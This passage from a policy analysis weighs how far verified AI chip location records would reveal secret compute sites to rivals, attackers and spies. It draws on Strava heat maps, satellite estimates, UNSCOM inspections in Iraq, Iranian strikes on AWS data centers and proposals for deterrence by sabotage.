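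The bases stood out because so few people around them used the app. A soldier's run in rural Syria showed up as a bright line on a dark background, while the same run in Central Park would have been lost among millions of others. WIRED's *Strava Data Heat Maps Expose Military Base Locations Around the World* (2018) describes how analysts still had to compare the map with Google Maps and earlier news reports. Several experts told the magazine that the method seemed to work best for Western sites in developing countries. Similarly, the weather archive would stand out if it held the only AI chips in its district, but much less so in a city with a dozen data centers.

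Strava's activity map could reveal more about military bases than satellite images did. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) quotes The Verge on the fact that satellite images already showed most of these bases, but adds that the map included individual users' data, which could include the patrol path of a single soldier. A rival who already knew about a base could therefore learn how people moved around it. FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map* quotes a Guardian report on a base that was missing from the satellite views on Google Maps and Apple Maps, but whose internal layout could be seen from joggers' routes.

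Chip records would be safer than Strava's map in some respects. A registry would be confidential unless someone stole or leaked it, whereas Strava published its data. Timing records are also far coarser than GPS tracks, and because chips stay on their racks, their records wouldn't trace a site's paths and fences as people's GPS tracks do.

Strava advised military users to opt out of its fitness map. This was good advice for future runs, because Strava had no list of soldiers to compare with the map and nobody expects a particular soldier to appear on it. A chip's absence is harder to hide because the seller knows the chip exists. Strava's users also appeared as anonymous dots, so analysts had to guess who they were, whereas a signed reply leaves little doubt about what sent it.

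### What rivals can already see

Added exposure includes only what a rival could not readily find out by other means, so it differs from one secret to the next. A state may want to hide that a site exists, where it is, how much computing power it has, who uses it or when it grew, and a rival may already know some of these. Added exposure also depends on the rival, since a great power with reconnaissance satellites can readily learn things that Varland's neighbor can't. A record that turns a suspicion into near certainty also adds exposure, even if the suspicion was correct.

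One objection to this concern is that rivals already know where the important clusters are, which is mostly true for the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 Epoch was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. By November 6 its estimate was 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent.

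Modern AI chips need so much cooling that most data centers have rows of fans on the roof or around the walls. These fans, together with backup generators and a substation, distinguish a data center from a warehouse. Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity from the type of equipment and the number and size of its fans, then uses that figure to estimate how much power the computers inside need.

Permits provide a check on estimates of a data center's capacity. Backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit in the United States, and local governments often put the applications online, sometimes with blueprints, the address and the owner's name. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which agreed almost exactly with the water flow stated in a permit. Epoch AI believes that about 80 percent of its power estimates across all sites are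 within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The method also works on at least one site in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. The estimate uses satellite images, company disclosures and data about Huawei's chips. An American location verification scheme would have no record of this site's AI chips, because they are Huawei's own. Such a scheme exposes only the chips that take part in it, while satellites can photograph a data center regardless of which chips it uses.

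These results come from Epoch AI, a research institute that uses commercial satellite images. Large states have spies and better satellite images, so Epoch AI's coverage is a low estimate of what they know. Not all of the remaining 55 percent of computing power is secret, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and sites that will need less than about 100 megawatts when complete.

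Even at New Carlisle, verified chip records would reveal the exact number of chips and their models, and would show changes before the next satellite photograph. Epoch AI usually has to infer the number of chips from the power supply. It considers calculating power from chips more reliable, but this is harder because operators rarely disclose how many chips they have. The records would therefore reduce commercial secrecy, but they would probably add little military intelligence about a campus whose owner announces its plans in advance.

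### Small, shared and hidden sites

Satellite images and permits are least useful for the clusters a state is most likely to hide. Epoch AI says it can miss data centers below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant share of the world's AI computing power. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Some governments publish no permits. Even when Epoch AI measures a building well, it may not know who rents the machines inside, because those contracts are often secret.

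Other researchers have had similar trouble. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* examines 451 possible AI sites and finds enough public evidence to confirm only 181. It treats the rest as unresolved rather than assuming they have no AI chips. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses aerial photographs and maps of building outlines to check the addresses of very large American data centers. It warns that photographs go out of date and that an address may belong to a different building on the same campus.

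A data center's size makes a large difference to whether it is detected. *How to Catch a GPU* discusses a 2025 program by Clymer that classifies data centers. The four sites it missed were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university cluster. The archive needed about 7 megawatts for its original 6,000 chips, and with 16,000 it needs far more than any site the program missed. Four misses are too few to establish a threshold, though, and a state might hide a larger site by deliberately disguising it, which the university had no reason to do.

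Scher and Thiergart think that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. The cluster's 6-megawatt load would be unremarkable, since a 2023 study counted about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. Hiding the same computing power would also get easier if chips continue to do 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, because it would need only about 1.5 megawatts after three years.

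Small clusters matter because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips each could contribute to a training run that needs 100,000. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state determined to break an agreement would accept a 30 percent higher cost to split the work this way. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory, with searches for buildings as a supplement. Fewer than 20 factories produce the chips, so the supply is easier to watch than every building with a large power connection.

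Tracking AI chips has an advantage for some secretive owners over a rule that makes states declare every data center above 5 megawatts. Such a rule would include classified government networks with no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that more than 80 percent of data center power went to computing other than AI. Tracking chips would not expose sites without AI chips, and would concentrate the exposure on military and intelligence sites that use them.

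*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar judgment about satellites. It describes six main ways to check compliance with an agreement and counts satellite images and open sources only as supplements, which would struggle to find data centers that are underwater or otherwise hidden and have good security. But hiding a data center also carries risks, since few companies have experience with underwater construction, for example, and every contractor a state hires is another possible informant. One of the six main methods is ordinary national intelligence work, including human sources and intercepted communications, and a rival may use it to learn of a site that satellites miss.

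Both teams want to track chips partly because hidden buildings are hard to find, which undermines the claim that rivals already know everything. If satellites could reliably find every cluster of 5,000 chips, treaty parties would need location records much less, and the records would expose little. Where satellites fail, the records are more useful but also expose more, often at the same site. Someone who defends location verification as a treaty tool can argue that the benefits justify this exposure, or look for ways to reduce it, but cannot also claim that rivals already know about small hidden sites. The export-control case differs because it does not require anyone to find a cluster.

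### Four kinds of site

No study has measured added exposure, so the ratings in this table are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Kind of site | What a capable rival can readily learn | What location records could add | Added exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public campus | Location, owner, approximate size, progress of construction | Exact number and models of chips, earlier notice of changes | Low |
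| Civilian site with a secret tenant | Location and approximate size of the whole site | Which chips belong to the tenant, if the purchaser or a change in reporting gives them away | Low to high |
| Cluster on a known base | Location of the base, perhaps new cooling and power equipment | That the base has AI chips, how many, and since when | Medium to high |
| Undeclared site | Possibly nothing | Existence, size, dates of growth and approximate location | High |

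A secret tenant's exposure depends mostly on who owns the chips. If a cloud company owns every chip in the building and rents some to an intelligence agency, the rented chips' records look like all the others. If the agency buys its own chips and installs them in the company's building, the purchaser's name may reveal the arrangement. Recording a less precise location would not help much, since the building is publicly known. Leaving the purchaser's name out of the registry would help, but regulators looking for smugglers would object.

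For a known base, the rival already has the location but no reason to think that the base does anything with AI. Timing that is accurate to 20 kilometers cannot distinguish the base from the nearest town, but if nothing in the town could power 16,000 chips, the rival can infer that the chips are at the base. It may have already noticed new cooling units there and guessed that they served an ordinary data center, in which case it could use the records to correct that guess.

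Undeclared sites have the most to lose from location records, but how much depends on their size. A hidden 50-megawatt cluster is already at considerable risk of being discovered from the air, so the records might only lead to its discovery sooner. A 5-megawatt cluster might otherwise stay hidden for years.

### What a missing chip reveals

Varland may decide to exempt the archive's 16,000 chips and report the other 34,000. If the rival knows how many chips Varland bought, it can subtract the reported chips to get the exact number of secret ones, though not their location or the number of sites. If it also knows the chip model, it can look for about 19 megawatts of electricity demand. Repeating the subtraction every few months would show how quickly the secret program is growing.

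The seller's government knows the total from export licenses. Other states would have to estimate it, and the tools for this are improving. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate how many AI chips each country has. An explorer for the database was added in October 2026. These estimates are probably too rough to reveal 16,000 missing chips in a country with a million, but a gap of that size would be hard to overlook in a country with 50,000.

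The gap reveals more if the chips reported their location before becoming exempt. The records would then show where each chip was when it stopped reporting, and the rival would know which batch had moved into secret work and in which week. Exempting chips from the time of purchase avoids this problem, but the purchaser's name may still be on the license.

How much a missing record reveals depends on how many ordinary chips are missing as well. If Varland exempts all 16,000 secret chips and a fraction *q* of the 34,000 ordinary ones, the secret share of the missing chips is:

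16,000 / (16,000 + 34,000*q*)

If no ordinary chips are missing from Varland's reports, every missing chip is secret. If 1 percent of the ordinary chips are missing, 98 percent of the missing chips are still secret. If half are missing, the figure drops to 48 percent. It falls to 32 percent, the secret share of all Varland's chips, only when Varland reports nothing. At that point a missing record doesn't help identify secret chips, but the verifier also has nothing to check.

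Ordinary chips that operators have switched off or put behind firewalls would help hide the archive to some extent, but a diligent verifier will keep asking about them until few remain unexplained. Refusing to explain can itself count against the owner. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal as a violation of procedure.

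The House version of the Chip Security Act would not require the records to include even public clusters in the United States, so a secret cluster there would not stand out by being missing.

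## Whether location records would help an attacker choose targets

If Varland and its neighbor went to war, a Varland cluster that sifts intercepted messages would be an obvious military target, and records of where Varland's chips are could help the neighbor destroy it.

Critics of the Chip Security Act have warned of something like this. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that any system for tracking chips would immediately become a cybersecurity weakness, and that the result could be a "global digital footprint" that gives away sensitive locations. Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, does not say who would use this footprint or what they would do with it. Turning his warning into an argument about military targets takes five premises:

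1. A hostile state gets hold of the records.
2. The records add to what it already knows.
3. They are precise enough to guide a search or a strike.
4. The site is worth attacking.
5. The danger outweighs the benefit of verification.

The case against verification on these grounds depends on all five. Hoefer himself gives a reason to doubt that the records would be precise enough. He says that a chip's location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and that location signals are easy to falsify. Data that unreliable would be of little use for targeting. But the records could be unreliable about smugglers and still help an attacker if smugglers falsify their locations and honest owners don't. They would then be most accurate for owners, such as Varland's intelligence agency, that have no reason to deceive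 the verifier but much to hide from an enemy.

### Who would hold the records

Supporters of the bill reply that nobody would hold a list of targets. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund says in *The Chip Security Act* that companies would receive the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Government agencies would not get a live feed. Signal timing would place a chip only to within about 50 miles.

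The assurance about who holds the data is weaker than it sounds, because both versions of the bill would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of chip locations and users. It could compile a list without receiving a live feed. Even if it chose not to, the companies' copies would still be useful to an attacker who stole them.

Giving the records to an international body might not keep them safe either. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, accused Iran of secretly obtaining and analyzing confidential agency documents some years earlier. The agency claimed "conclusive evidence" of this. Iran was under inspection, so it presumably wanted to learn what the inspectors knew about it, not to find targets. But a state that can get an inspection agency's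 files on itself may also be able to get its files on a rival.

Under an agreement between Varland and its neighbor, the neighbor could be the verifier, so it would not need to steal the location records. The first premise, that an attacker could obtain the records, is therefore quite plausible for export controls and close to certain for some treaty designs.

### Finding, confirming and aiming

To hit a secret cluster, an attacker has to find the building, confirm what it is used for, and get coordinates accurate enough to target it. Location records help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

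Suppose timing places the archive's chips in a circle with a radius of 10 kilometers, which is more precise than any published measurement of an AI chip. The circle covers 314 square kilometers. If the archive is 200 meters long and 100 meters wide, the circle is about 15,700 times its area, so a missile aimed at a random point in the circle would almost certainly miss. With the CAIS Action Fund's radius of 50 miles (about 80 kilometers), the circle covers about 20,000 square kilometers, which is roughly the area of Slovenia and a million times the area of the archive.

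A circle like that is too imprecise to aim with, but combined with a chip count, it can shorten a search and help confirm what a building is for, as it did for the rival who distinguished the archive from a paper mill, a foundry and a warehouse.

| Task | What the attacker needs | What a 10-kilometer circle and a chip count provide | What a registry with true addresses provides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
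| Finding | A short list of buildings | A smaller area to search | The building |
| Confirming | Good evidence of what the building is for | Some evidence, if few other buildings fit | Strong evidence that it holds AI chips |
| Aiming | Coordinates accurate to a few meters | Nothing useful | Coordinates, with the help of a map |

The lack of coordinates protects the archive less than it seems to, because coordinates are the easiest of these details to get. Once the neighbor knows which building is the archive, it can read the position off a satellite photograph. A coarse circle protects the archive only while the neighbor cannot tell which building in the circle it is.

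Continuing checks could also help an attacker after a strike. If the archive's chips normally reply every hour and all stop on the night of the attack, the neighbor quickly has a sign that it hit something, although a cut cable would look the same. If some of the chips reply from another district a month later, the neighbor learns where Varland moved the surviving chips. Varland could prevent this by setting its chips to stop replying when war breaks out. But it could not withdraw the last recorded location, which could remain useful to an attacker because 19 megawatts of equipment is hard to move.

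### How inspection data served planners in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to disarm Iraq. In December 1998, UNSCOM reported that Iraq was obstructing its work and withdrew its inspectors. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox.

*The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reported that accusations by Scott Ritter, a former inspector, had helped raise suspicions that the Americans had used information gathered for UNSCOM to target units close to Saddam Hussein. On the same day in the Washington Post, the defense analyst William Arkin gave a more detailed account, based on the target list and on communications with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. According to Arkin, the folders UNSCOM had prepared for inspecting particular buildings and offices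 became the basis of the folders that pilots and missile crews used in December.

Arkin counted 49 of the 100 targets as parts of the regime itself, such as palaces, secret police offices and guard barracks. Only 13 were connected with chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles. The Americans had not known about some of the sites in 1991, so the inspections seem to have added a good deal to what the planners could have learned otherwise.

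His account also shows how much confirmation can matter. General Anthony Zinni, the American commander for the region, insisted on bombing only sites that his staff had identified with high certainty. Planners left out suspected chemical and biological weapons sites because they could not identify them specifically enough. They had much better information about missile factories. Conversino (2005) writes in *Operation DESERT FOX*, a US Air Force journal article, that UNSCOM had catalogued where the hardest-to-replace equipment was in these factories. He also writes that American and British planners benefited from the information UNSCOM had gathered over several years, but he relies partly on Arkin, so his article is not fully independent support.

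According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages from the security services. The administration gave UNSCOM the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for using the same organizations to guard its illegal weapons and its rulers. Newspapers went further and reported, based on sources in the UN Secretary-General's office, that the intercepted messages had helped with targeting. An article hosted by Global Policy Forum described this as unclear.

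Gellman (1999) reported a second eavesdropping operation that UNSCOM had not approved. In 1996, the commission began sending pictures from its remote cameras to Baghdad by radio. American government employees and documents indicated that the technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside to intercept ordinary military communications. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's head until 1997, did not believe it, because Iraqi counterintelligence kept taking the stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. American spokesmen declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials. Ekeus was more willing to believe other charges, and in The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* he says he knew the United States wanted to find out where Saddam Hussein was hiding, which would have been useful for targeting him personally.

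Data from UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq probably helped an attacker choose targets, though this has not been officially established. But UNSCOM's inspectors had been inside the buildings, and its cameras eventually covered more than 300 sites. Timing a chip's replies does not provide comparable detail about particular offices.

The CAIS Action Fund says air-gapped facilities could comply with the bill through either an on-site audit or certification by an American-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. An audit may suit an owner who is worried about hackers, but it gives the auditor the address and probably a look at the layout. An owner who is mainly worried about bombs might prefer a location check that only places the chips within a 50-mile circle.

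### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

The fourth premise is harder to dismiss now that Iran has attacked data centers. On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS). AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from fire suppression caused further damage.

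According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline, and several banks and a ride-hailing service reported disruptions. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost data.

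It is less certain why Iran chose these sites. Its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there, and AWS declined to comment. An early report, Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), described it as unclear whether Iran had aimed at Amazon at all, and the Guards had an obvious interest in presenting the damage as deliberate. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the American government keeps its classified work on US soil, although the strikes may have affected contractor data. In July, the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributes this to the Guards and Iranian state-linked media, so it is best treated as a claim.

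The attacks make it much more believable that an enemy would bomb an AI cluster, but they also show that an enemy can do so without chip location records. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that large data centers are hard to hide, even though Amazon does not normally disclose how many it has. For sites like these, location records would add little exposure and would hardly change an attacker's list of targets.

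Iran claimed to know who used the Bahrain site. Chip locations alone don't reveal this, but a registry that names purchasers might. If a defense ministry's name appeared next to 2,000 chips in a commercial data center, an enemy would have a better reason to attack that building than any the Revolutionary Guards gave publicly. In theory, a registry could also protect a building by showing that no ministry had chips there, but an enemy who suspected secret tenants would have little reason to believe it.

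A site is a more attractive target when its owner would lose more from an attack. Amazon designs its services so that other sites can take over when one fails, and AP found the disruption in March to be local and limited. AI development may be more fragile. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the most advanced AI sites are distinctive because they concentrate so much value in a single facility, and because losing one could quickly become a strategic disadvantage. The paper says reinforced buildings, underground construction and air defenses could offer protection, but warns that they are costly and may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones.

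Brookings is particularly concerned about AI data centers planned in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia under agreements announced in May 2025, because host governments cannot guarantee that a building will survive a regional war. The Chip Security Act would cover the chips in these data centers because they would be American exports, but not the same chips in Texas. The main danger to the data centers comes from where they are, and keeping chip locations secret would do little to reduce it, since the sites would be enormous and their owners have publicized them.

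The targeting argument is strongest for a site that is valuable but inconspicuous, such as the archive. It also depends on the attacker. A great power with spies and good satellites might find the archive anyway, and a state without long-range weapons could not do much with the archive's location. The records would be most useful to a state that has many missiles or drones but limited means of finding targets. Several countries that might buy AI chips under an American license have such neighbors.

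### Iran's accusations against its inspectors

Iran attacked data centers in 2026, but it also says inspections exposed its own sites to attack. Israel struck Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States later joined. Both countries attacked again in 2026. According to *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, an AFP report published by Space War, nuclear sites were bombed repeatedly in both wars. Iranian officials have since blamed the IAEA on several grounds that are easy to confuse.

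The most serious charge is that the IAEA passed secrets to Israel. In June 2025, TASS relayed a report by the Iranian news agency Fars, in which an unnamed Iranian intelligence source said that documents taken from Israel showed the agency had secretly forwarded Tehran's confidential letters. Fars also alleged that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. When an Iranian outlet published the first documents, Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) said that they did not appear to contain concrete evidence. Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and hardly neutral, but the burden of proof lies with Iran. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, accused Grossi in November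 of relaying information to the country's enemies.

Iran has also complained that the IAEA gave Israel an excuse to attack. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief* quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baqaei as saying that Israel used the board's resolution as a "final pretext". This complaint is about how Israel justified the attack rather than how it found its targets.

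Iran has also objected to Grossi's public statements. In March 2026, he said the agency did not know the status of a new enrichment facility in an underground complex at Isfahan, which inspectors had not yet visited. Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks* reports that Iranian diplomats called his comments on the location of nuclear materials and facilities "deeply troubling". This complaint is at least about location, but it came after the first war and shortly after the second began.

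None of these accusations is public proof that IAEA records guided a strike. In the commentary *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, Darya Dolzikova of the British defense think tank RUSI points out that Israel cited its own intelligence as its reason for attacking. She is not convinced that politics drove the agency's conclusions, because its concerns are long-standing and several directors general have shared them.

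However, Dolzikova thinks the strikes may persuade other governments that openness does not prevent attacks and may even help enemies identify targets. Iran's accusations help spread this view whether or not they are true. After the June 2025 strikes, Iran passed a law suspending all cooperation with the IAEA. A year later, the agency called its lack of access to Iranian sites a "proliferation concern", according to AFP.

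Iraq had done something similar in 1998. Conversino notes that UN inspectors did not return for four years, and that Iraqi officials later said they preferred sanctions without inspections to sanctions with them. A verifier that uses its records to plan an attack, or is believed to have done so, can expect to lose access. This gives Varland's neighbor a reason to handle the records carefully in peacetime, but the threat of losing future records will hardly restrain it once it has decided to go to war.

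Secrecy has not been a reliable defense either. In March 2003, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq. The United States invaded anyway, and Dolzikova thinks the IAEA's failure to discover the full extent of Iraq's earlier program had damaged the agency's credibility in Washington. She warns Iran that ambiguity about its program is more likely to convince its enemies that it wants a bomb. If Varland hides 16,000 chips and its neighbor notices that they are unaccounted for, the neighbor may suspect something more threatening than an archive of intercepted messages.

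### Whether visible sites deter

Some strategists think that rivals should be able to threaten each other's AI sites. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that expects a rival to build an AI system powerful enough to dominate the others could sabotage the project, probably by cyberattack but if necessary by physically attacking the data centers. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from rushing to build such a system.

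The same strategy favors location checks on chips. AI Frontiers notes that a report Schmidt co-wrote in 2025 argued for an approach similar to timing by landmark servers. The stated reason for such checks is to keep chips away from smugglers, but a state that relies on the threat of sabotage also has to know what it could sabotage. On this view, the targeting argument is right that location records would help an attacker choose targets, but wrong to treat this as a drawback, because exposure to attack keeps each side from racing.

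*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that knowing where clusters are could inform enforcement. If Varland broke an agreement, the other parties would know where to demand an inspection, and where to strike if they decided to use force. Someone who values location records for this reason cannot also reassure Varland that the records would be useless for targeting.

Deterrence by sabotage depends on recognizing a dangerous project in time, and critics doubt that states could do so. Location records would help less than their supporters might hope because, as the CAIS Action Fund stresses, the checks verify "where chips are, not what they compute". That limit is a good answer to worries about spying, but it is a problem for deterrence, since a cluster of 100,000 chips may be training a system that rivals would fear or just answering customers' questions. A state that waits for certainty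 may act too late, but if it acts sooner, it may bomb a data center that runs customer service software.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also has a weakness. Nuclear deterrence is most stable when each side has some weapons that would survive a surprise attack, which is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines. An AI cluster is harder to hide because it is a large building that stays in one place and needs a constant supply of electricity. If both sides also use such clusters to run their defenses, each will fear losing its own to a first strike. In a crisis, more precise knowledge of where the other side's clusters are could tempt either side to attack first.

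If rivals credibly threatened to bomb large clusters, a state would have another reason to split a training run among small hidden ones despite the extra cost, as Scher and Thiergart expect a determined cheat to do. The new sites would not appear in the location records that deterrence was supposed to rely on.

A strike also might not end a project. At the end of Desert Fox, the American defense secretary, William Cohen, said that the bombing had set Iraq's missile program back by at least a year, and Zinni raised the estimate to two years several weeks later. But Conversino cites a 2004 investigation by the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which found that work on missiles sped up after the bombing and the inspectors' departure the same week. The inspectors had been the attackers' best source of information about the program.

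The wars in Iran and the Gulf leave open whether visibility deters attacks. Attackers bombed nuclear sites under inspection and data centers that anyone could find, so visibility did not protect those sites. But the theory is about two states that hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects, and neither case involved such states.

Even if the theory is right, it mainly supports making the largest clusters visible, because those could train the most powerful systems. Rivals can already see most of them from above. The archive's 16,000 chips sort intercepted messages, and revealing them would give the neighbor another target without deterring Varland from building anything the neighbor fears.

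## Espionage and political pressure based on chip locations

Varland's neighbor could use the archive's location without going to war. Its intelligence service might try to get closer to the staff, cables and machines there for espionage. A government could also use what it knows about Varland's chips to pressure Varland into doing something it would otherwise refuse to do.

### What a spy gains from a location

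Recruiting an insider requires the least precise location information. Timings from three landmark servers placed the archive within an area of 830 square kilometers, and most of its engineers, electricians and guards probably live nearby. In a rural district of that size, few people know how to run a large cluster, so the neighbor would have few people to approach. A capital city might have thousands of such people, so the timings would hardly help.

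A spy needs an exact address to get equipment close to the machines. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, a Lawfare analysis, Shah and Feldman (2026) describe how a spy could do this in a colocation data center, which rents space to several companies. By their count, colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity. One company's servers may be inches from another's, and short-term local contractors often do the maintenance. A tenant or technician with regular access could hide surveillance equipment nearby or replace a component with an altered one that sends information elsewhere. Flaws in shared software also sometimes let one tenant see into another's systems.

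Shah and Feldman cite no case in which a tenant did this to an AI developer. The one real incident they cite is from 2024, when American officials shut down a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming because they feared surveillance. The shutdown shows that the US government treats a data center's closeness to a secret site as a security problem in itself, though it doesn't prove that any spying took place.

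Chip records would seldom help anyone find a shared data center, because its owner advertises it. A spy is more likely to lack the list of tenants, which landlords rarely publish. A registry that names chip purchasers would supply part of that list. For example, if a country's defense ministry kept 2,000 of its own chips in a commercial data center, a neighboring country could find the ministry's name in the registry and have a front company rent the next rack.

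The archive doesn't rent out racks, but it has a single 60-kilometer cable, which the neighbor could tap once it has identified the building. Encryption should protect the messages, but the neighbor could still tell from the volume of traffic when the agency is busy. Shah and Feldman don't discuss cable taps, and a state that hides a building will presumably also guard its cable.

### Trackers in the crates

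A spy needs a shipping address and a date to tamper with a delivery. Governments have reportedly tampered with deliveries, including recent shipments of AI chips. Gizmodo's *U.S. Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting American Chips* describes an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had hidden location trackers in shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. These included servers from Dell and Super Micro with Nvidia and AMD chips. Unnamed sources said that BIS was typically involved and that the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations might take part.

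Nvidia told Gizmodo that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products. This is consistent with the report that officials added trackers to catch smugglers, since they could do so after the chips left Nvidia's hands. The report does not suggest that the trackers could read any data, but someone able to open a crate and add a tracker could also add something more harmful. Gizmodo notes that the Snowden leaks appeared to show the National Security Agency putting surveillance tools into routers and other equipment bound for foreign countries.

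Location verification adds little to this danger when the spy works for the exporting country, because its officials can already get the delivery address from licenses and shipping papers. It could add more when the spy works for the neighbor. If 500 of the archive's chips stopped replying over a few months, the neighbor might guess that they had failed and that replacements were on the way.

Supporters of open checks can also cite hidden trackers to support their case. An owner who runs location software knows it is there and can inspect it, whereas the buyer of a server with a hidden tracker is unaware of it.

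### One store of records or several

The neighbor would have to steal the location records unless it was the verifier. One proposed safeguard is to leave the records with chipmakers instead of putting them all in a government database. How much this helps depends on how the records are divided.

Suppose that thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of breaking into any given store of records. With one central store, there is a 5 percent chance that they get everything. If six companies each keep the records of their own chips, the chance that thieves get into at least one of them is:

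1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent

Thefts are then more frequent, but each one exposes only some of the records. However, all the chips in Varland's archive came from one company, so the chance that thieves learn about the whole installation is still 5 percent.

Each extra copy of a chip's location record raises the risk of a leak. If the manufacturer, the Commerce Department and the host country's government all hold the same record, and each has a 5 percent chance of losing it, the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent. Splitting each record would make it much safer, with one store holding the positions and another the purchasers' names. Thieves would have to break into both to connect the two, which has a 0.25 percent chance. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the break-ins are independent, while a capable intelligence service would try every store and might find the same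 flaw in several. An auditor would also have to recombine the two halves to compare a chip's position with its license.

Governments and companies are creating separate records of AI chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence runs a small program on customers' servers that streams data to an Nvidia cloud service, according to Converge Digest. Malaysia, which hosts many American chips, also wants a list. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning data centers there would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, later said that only GPUs under American export controls would count, according to *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* in The Straits Times. This would reduce paperwork for some operators, but the list would then consist of the chips of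 most interest to spies.

Governments lose control of sensitive files, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did if its accusation against Iran is correct. In November 2026, Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) described a more recent American case, an apparent breach of the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database used by police forces across the country. Investigators had not established who was responsible or how much the intruders saw. Representative Michael McCaul said he had been told that it was not an attack by a foreign adversary, but warned that outdated federal systems make one more likely.

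Records can also be released legally. The same month, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority to release records of the chip sales to Chinese companies that the Commerce Department had approved. The release served public debate and did not reveal any chip's location. Still, a foreign government that trusts the Commerce Department to keep a secret also has to consider what Congress might publish.

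### Whether companies already know more

The CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, replies that location is among the less revealing things that companies record. Operators already track the power consumption and temperature of every GPU, and power patterns can show when someone is training a model. The group argues that if businesses accept this monitoring, they can accept a rough location check.

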